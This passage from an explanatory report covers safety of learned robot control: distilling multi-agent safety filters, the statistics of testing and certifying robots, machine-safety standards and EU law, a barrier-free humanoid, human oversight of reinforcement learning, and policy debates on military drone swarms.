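A joint filter for a whole team has to handle every pair of robots, and the number of pairs grows from 3 for three robots to 190 for 20. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, found that one filter calculation took 0.3 milliseconds for three robots. For 20, it took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time between commands. The filter also needs every robot's position and proposed action. Chiu and colleagues faced tighter computing limits because their drones carry a 168-megahertz processor with 192 kilobytes of memory. They used a barrier function only to shape the reward during training and flew up to six drones without it.

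Removing a filter after training is dangerous because the filter can make a policy's bad proposals look good in the training data, as a recovery controller can. When Gadipudi and colleagues trained a policy with SAC behind a filter and then switched the filter off, the robots collided in 98 percent of episodes.

Their solution has two parts. First, the policy learns from the commands the robots carried out after the filter corrected them, not from its own rejected proposals. Because the filter usually keeps robots out of danger, these data contain few near-collisions. The second part, which they call filter distillation, therefore adds artificial states in which robots are close to walls, obstacles or one another. The program calculates what the filter would do in each state and trains the policy to imitate it. No robot has to enter these states, and the team recorded no collisions during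 training.

The table shows what each part contributes. The researchers trained the policies with three robots and four obstacles, and also tested them with 16 robots and two obstacles. The robots had to cross the centre of a circle to reach the opposite side, using only what they could sense nearby.

| Training | Episodes with a collision, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots | Goals reached, 16 robots |
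|---|---|---|---|
| SAC behind a filter | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Executed commands only | 8.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Both parts | 0% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

Across six combinations of robot dynamics, team size and number of obstacles, the full method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes with local sensing. The main baseline was CBF-RL, an earlier method that adds a barrier term to the reward. It did about as well with one robot but collided in up to 44 percent of episodes with three robots. With four obstacles, CBF-RL also reached few goals even when its filter was on, so the comparison may reflect the weakness of that reward more than the effect of removing filters.

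Policies that had no collisions in the training scenes still collided in larger groups, some far more often than others. When the researchers reduced the weight on distillation to a fifth, the three-robot team still had no collisions and reached 98 percent of its goals instead of 93. But with 16 robots, the share of episodes with collisions rose from 7 to 36 percent. Tests on the three-robot team alone would therefore have favored the more dangerous policy.

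Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a bound on how unsafe the policy can become. Let ν be how much faster the policy lets the safety margin h shrink than the filter would allow. If ν never exceeds ν̄, then h never falls below −ν̄/α, so errors do not build up over time. In their simulations, α was 3 and the filter kept an extra 7.5 centimetres from obstacles. A robot therefore cannot hit an obstacle while ν stays below 3 × 0.075 = 0.225 metres per second.

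Nobody can guarantee that ν stays that low in every state, so they also bound the probability of a collision at each step by

C · E[ν²] / (α × margin)²

where the average is over the invented states. C measures how much more often the working robots meet any kind of state than the invented set includes it. One five-robot policy had a typical ν of 0.05 metres per second. With the coverage the team measured for obstacles, the bound is about 4 percent per step. An episode can last 1,000 steps, so the bound for a whole episode exceeds 100 percent and rules nothing out. In tests, this policy collided in 0.7 percent of episodes. The proof helps to explain why distillation works, but the tests are the better evidence of how well it works.

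These bounds apply to robots that can change velocity instantly. For robots with momentum, the error from acting at intervals can use up nearly the whole margin, so the researchers relied on tests.

They then flew three or five drones in 18 flights without a filter. In 17 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other, two drones touched in a narrow opening between obstacles. The drones had followed their commands accurately, so the fault was in the policy. One failure in 18 flights is consistent with a true failure rate from well under 1 percent to about 27 percent.

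### Filters and learned safety compared

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Behavior-Based Cooperative Navigation* (Dawood, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compares the same policies with and without a filter, which makes the filter's drawbacks easier to see. The robots move in formation, and each has a filter that predicts the robot's next few movements and chooses a safe command close to the policy's. The table gives the results of 1,000 simulated trials without obstacles. MASAC and MADDPG are existing learning methods for teams.

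| Policy | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dawood and colleagues' own | 98.6% reached, 1.4% collided | 99.5% reached, 0.5% timed out |
| MASAC | 58% reached, 9% collided, 33% timed out | 68% reached, 32% timed out |
| MADDPG | 10% reached, 58% collided, 33% timed out | 10% reached, 90% timed out |

In tests, the filter prevented every collision. Robots using the MASAC policy also reached more goals with it. Robots using MADDPG did not, and they nearly always timed out where they had previously collided. A conventional planner with no learning also avoided every collision, but it timed out in 86 percent of trials. The filter's formula penalises closeness to other robots without strictly forbidding it, so these results do not prove that the filter will always prevent collisions.

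Dawood and colleagues penalized their policy during training whenever the filter changed its command. The policy learned to give commands that required less correction, which is why it rarely collided without the filter. In trials with obstacles, switching the filter off raised the collision rate from zero to 2.5 percent and left the success rate at 96 percent. The filter therefore had almost no effect on the performance of a policy this good. It also prevented collisions on real robots whose policies had barely begun to learn.

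The results here support only part of the drone-racing researchers' conclusion that robots will learn safety through interaction and not from separate constraints. Interaction matters, since robots with a filter and a poor policy stay safe but make no progress. But the results don't support leaving out the constraints. Learned avoidance became less reliable as groups grew, both for the methods that Guo and colleagues tested and for the distilled policies, and drones touched each other even though they had trained with an excellent teacher.

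The case for a filter is weaker when its model is poor. Guo and colleagues say their controller is less suited to tasks such as carrying objects, which require contact and involve forces that are hard to predict. A small drone may also lack the sensors or computing power to run a filter. Where engineers can model the motion, a filter gives them specific things to measure on every robot before certification, such as whether its brakes reach 2 metres per second squared and its commands arrive within 25 milliseconds. They have no comparable measurement for what a neural network will do in a crowd it has not encountered before.

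## Testing, certification and human oversight

Before a robot with a learned policy goes to work, someone has to decide how much testing is enough.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a robot fails on a fraction p of its trials, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that such a record leaves open, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce it 5 percent of the time:

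(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

At 95 percent confidence, a robot that completes 13 runs without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 21 percent. The robot arm that completed 50 control-cabinet assemblies in a row could still have a rate of about 6 percent. Showing that a rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs if there are no failures, about 4,700 if there is one, and about 6,300 if there are two.

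A robot has to be much better than the requirement to pass such a test reliably. One that fails once in 2,000 trials on average, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At one failure in 10,000, the chance is 74 percent.

Repeated testing can also let a bad policy through. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing. If a developer retrains after every failed test and the new policies are no better, the chance that one of the first 14 policies passes is just over half. A certifier therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

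Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99 percent of them right still makes 100 mistakes a day. Three days of flawless work would show that the rate is below one mistake a day. Injuries have to be far rarer than that. Showing that the robot hurts someone less than once in 10 million movements would take more than eight years of work without an injury.

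A hundred robots could collect many test movements in a month, but these would not be independent trials. Suppose a policy fails only in buildings with glass walls, and engineers test it on 3,000 trips in ten buildings that have none. The sample size for this flaw is ten, the number of buildings. Even if the engineers chose the buildings at random, they could say with 95 percent confidence only that the policy fails in no more than about 26 percent of all buildings. Running one policy on 100 robots also does not provide 100 independent tests of a flaw they all share.

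### When earlier evidence stops counting

A test result applies only to the network weights that were tested. For the filter-free robot teams in the previous section, changing one training setting made large groups far more likely to collide, although small teams stayed safe. After retraining, engineers can catch some regressions by replaying recorded situations and checking that the new policy responds as the old one did. But if the new policy acts slightly differently, the robot ends up in situations that the recordings do not contain.

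Frequent updates make it harder to test each version adequately. A robot that makes 100 trips a day needs a month to complete 3,000, so monthly updates would replace each version just as its test ended. A simulator can run 3,000 trips in minutes, but the result puts a bound only on the failure rate in simulation. How well that bound applies to the real robot depends on the sim-to-real gap.

Moving robots to a new setting has a similar effect, even if their policy stays the same. Trips through an empty warehouse at night are poor evidence of how they will behave during a day shift with people and forklifts.

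### Standards for robots at work

Machine safety rules mostly avoid this problem by placing few requirements on the main controller. They rely instead on safety functions, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, which work whatever the main controller does. Engineers commonly design these to performance level d of the standard ISO 13849, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Proving this by testing alone would take one robot about 340 years, so engineers calculate the figure from the known failure rates of relays, sensors and processors, and from how these parts are duplicated and monitored. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network, so it is hard to use a learned policy for a safety function. The policy can still act as the main controller, however opaque it is, within the limits that the safety functions set.

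In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published a revised first part of ISO 10218, the main standard for factory robots. This part covers robots for industrial settings and excludes places open to the public. It defines the robot as an incomplete machine because the gripper, the task and any fencing come later. Its stated scope does not distinguish between learned and hand-written controllers.

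ISO 10218 suits a robot arm bolted to the floor, which usually becomes safe when someone cuts the power, but a walking robot falls over when it loses power. In a proposal for a new standard, the British standards body BSI describes the gap in the existing ones. The rules for driverless trucks exclude robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving about, and the standard for service robots does not cover industry. Companies were already using actively balancing robots when BSI wrote the proposal.

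The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in June 2026, open for consultation among national bodies. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European version that began in January. The draft covers robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, so the same rules apply to learned and conventional balance controllers. It excludes flying robots and any workplace with unrestricted public access, so it would not have applied to the humanoid that lurched at a festival crowd in Taishan. A second part is planned on fitting these robots into a particular workplace.

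American rules go further on groups of robots. The mobile-robot standard R15.08, as ANSI describes it, treats a fleet of robots as one system. A part published in 2026 sets out the duties of companies that use the robots. However, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) concluded from 121 studies that standards generally lag behind the technology.

### European law

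Two EU laws deal with machine learning directly. One is the Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must be involved if a safety function uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A machine with such behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

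It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers a frozen policy, which changed during training but no longer does. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned components out of their safety functions, since a learned policy with a conventional emergency stop may need no outside assessment. Separating the policy from the safety function is sensible for a four-wheeled delivery robot but harder for a humanoid, because the policy that makes it walk may also keep it upright while it stops.

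The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment. The people in charge of a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stop it. If the system keeps learning after sale, substantial changes require a new assessment unless the provider planned them and had them assessed at the start. To avoid a new assessment, the provider therefore has to predict what the system will learn. As adopted, the Act applied these duties to products such as machinery from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until as late as August 2028.

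### A humanoid without barriers

In September 2026, the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot designed to work near people without the barrier that earlier Digits needed. An Agility executive complained that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs plexiglass walls, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report.

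Agility's Digit 5 robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and stops or sits down if it might hit one. Agility says that a software-based safety control mechanism governs this response in real time. As described, this matches the division that the standards favour, in which one system does the work and another keeps it within limits. However, the company's account omits the most important detail, whether the safety mechanism relies on the AI to detect people. If it does, the safety function includes a learned component. A detector that recognises 99 percent of approaching people would miss an average of two a day in an aisle where 200 people walk past each day.

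A robot takes time to sit down. Safety engineers usually assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot needs two seconds to sit, it has to detect an approaching person at least 3.2 metres away, and further away if the robot is also walking towards them.

Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customers' sites. Even if nobody had been hurt in that time, the record would rule out only injury rates above about one in 21,700 hours. A warehouse with 150 robots working 16 hours a day would reach 21,700 robot-hours in nine days. Nearly all of the 65,000 hours must have come from earlier models working behind barriers, so they are stronger evidence that the robot can lift bins than that people can safely stand next to it.

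There is little independent opinion on Digit 5. Bloomberg's reporter noted that legged humanoids are less predictable than wheeled robots and more dangerous near people. Claims Journal mentions no outside test of Digit 5's safety system. The standard for balancing robots is unfinished, so assessors have no agreed test to apply.

### The 2021 argument about oversight

Human oversight is meant to catch problems that designers did not foresee. In *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021) argued that reinforcement learning would make this oversight harder. Most AI at the time supported decisions that a doctor or lawyer would have made anyway, so a person could approve each one. But a system that controls a building's energy use might make too many small decisions for anyone to review, even afterwards.

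They were also concerned that a deployed system may keep learning faster than its supervisors can follow, and that when many agents learn together, it is harder to understand or correct any one of them. They expected better simulators to let a company train a policy in private and release it when finished, so outsiders would see fewer of the early mistakes that could warn them of problems.

Five years on, Whittlestone and colleagues were clearly right that speed makes human oversight difficult, though less so for the kind of system they used as an example. The policy at the ENEOS chemical plant controls a process slow enough that operators could review its recommendations by hand during the trial. The tokamak policies issue 10,000 commands a second, so oversight consists of limits that people set beforehand and an automatic handover. Whittlestone and colleagues also anticipated this arrangement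 and questioned whether a threshold that shuts the system down is enough oversight. It probably is for a plasma discharge that lasts seconds in an empty hall, but a robot among people can do harm without crossing any threshold that its designers thought to set.

Continual learning has spread more slowly than the 2021 paper predicted. The paper argued that most important uses would need it, because a frozen policy suits only static surroundings. Yet the walking robots, racing drones and tokamaks described earlier all ran frozen policies, and domain randomisation gave those policies some tolerance of change. AgiBot's robots, which learn on a production line, are an exception. The paper did predict that the first deployments would use frozen policies, and added that engineers lacked adequate ways to verify even those. The statistics above suggest that engineers still lack them.

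There is still little evidence about groups of learning robots, because few have left the laboratory. The Melbourne drone show illustrates a more ordinary risk. Its pilot did not know about the wind display, and adding learning would not have made the pilot's job easier.

The Unitree videos showed the public many warning signs but gave little reliable information about what had gone wrong. The concern about private training has therefore held up, though in an unexpected way.

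### Military drones and swarms

Armed forces have the strongest reasons to let one person direct many machines. Reports on military systems tend to conflate three questions: whether a weapon selects its own target, whether drones coordinate with each other, and whether any of the software learned by trial and error. For example, a drone can recognise a tank with a network trained on labelled pictures and follow hand-written rules for everything else, in which case none of its software learned by trial and error.

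The best-documented use of reinforcement learning is Helsing's fighter agent Centaur, which only signalled to the pilot on board when to fire.

The largest figure for swarms comes from Ukraine, where software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, according to Fink and Westlake (2026) in *NATO Drones*. The software helps determine which drone is best placed to continue a mission, given its position, payload and chances of survival. The operator confirms the target and decides whether to attack. Fink and Westlake develop such systems, so they have an interest in the case they make. They do not say that Swarmer used reinforcement learning, how many missions involved several drones, or how often the software failed.

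In September 2026, a Swedish drone picked its own target and struck it, according to Amir (2026) in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Some human direction remained, because the drone relied on a map that a person had drawn before the flight.

One military argument for coordinated drones is that when each drone needs its own pilot, a unit can fly only as many as it has pilots, and jamming can cut the link to any drone. Fink and Westlake argue that drones that navigate and divide up tasks by themselves can carry on when satellite navigation fails. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argues that cheap, mass-produced drones can defeat expensive weapons.

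The promise of human control is also weakest under jamming. An operator can confirm a target only while the link works. If the link fails afterwards, the drone acts on a decision that may be minutes old, and a bus may have pulled up in the meantime. Fink and Westlake acknowledge that there may then be little chance to correct bad intelligence, and that autonomy "can accelerate the consequences". They propose getting better information before launch.

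Supervising many robots can overload an operator even when the communication link is perfect. If each of 20 drones needs a decision every five minutes, and a careful decision takes 30 seconds, the operator has ten minutes of work every five minutes. The operator can keep up only by halving the time spent on each decision.

Test results are also a less reliable guide to a robot's performance in war than in a warehouse. The 3/n rule assumes that the robot will meet the same mix of situations in use as in testing, but an enemy looks for situations in which it fails. The human-executed attack on KataGo shows that this search may need few resources. If armies respond by retraining their robots in the field, they lose part of their test evidence each time. *Synthetic and federated training* (Thomas, 2026) reports that militaries are increasingly considering this kind of real-time battlefield learning.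 It would bring back the problem of continual learning in the setting where there is least time to test.

### US policy

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires rigorous verification and realistic testing, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a person selects the target or group of targets for a semi-autonomous or "human in the loop" weapon, a category that includes some missiles that guide themselves after launch. Swarmer's software, as Fink and Westlake describe it, would fall into this category.

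The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, so a drone's training method does not change its category. These categories are disputed. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning and that the existing definitions need an update.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One stated aim is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the revision compressed testing or curtailed human judgment. A yearly review makes sense for software that changes every few months. But testing time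 serves a purpose, because halving the number of trials doubles the failure rate that a unit cannot rule out.

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, though it does not define human judgment (the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* gives the text). The bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The reporting duty may be more useful than the human judgment provision, because outsiders currently have counts of missions but almost no counts of failures.

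On 30 September, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon planned to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, under an internal memo of 30 November, the command is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if no legislation comes.

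### The UN talks

The 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. They gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and left open whether it will be binding. Decisions need consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms while Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

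The Swiss chair called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross disagreed and regretted the lack of a clear mandate (ICRC, 2026). Three days after the conference, the Red Cross's president told the Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*).

Russia's position has some merit, since an attack on civilians is illegal whatever weapon is used. But the laws of war require a commander to judge whether a particular attack will distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the commander cannot do that without knowing how the weapon will behave. This may be impossible to know if the weapon adapts after its last test, or if it is a swarm in which each drone responds to the others. The experts could address this without settling the whole argument over autonomy, for example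 by requiring states to freeze a weapon's software between tests and repeat the tests after every change.
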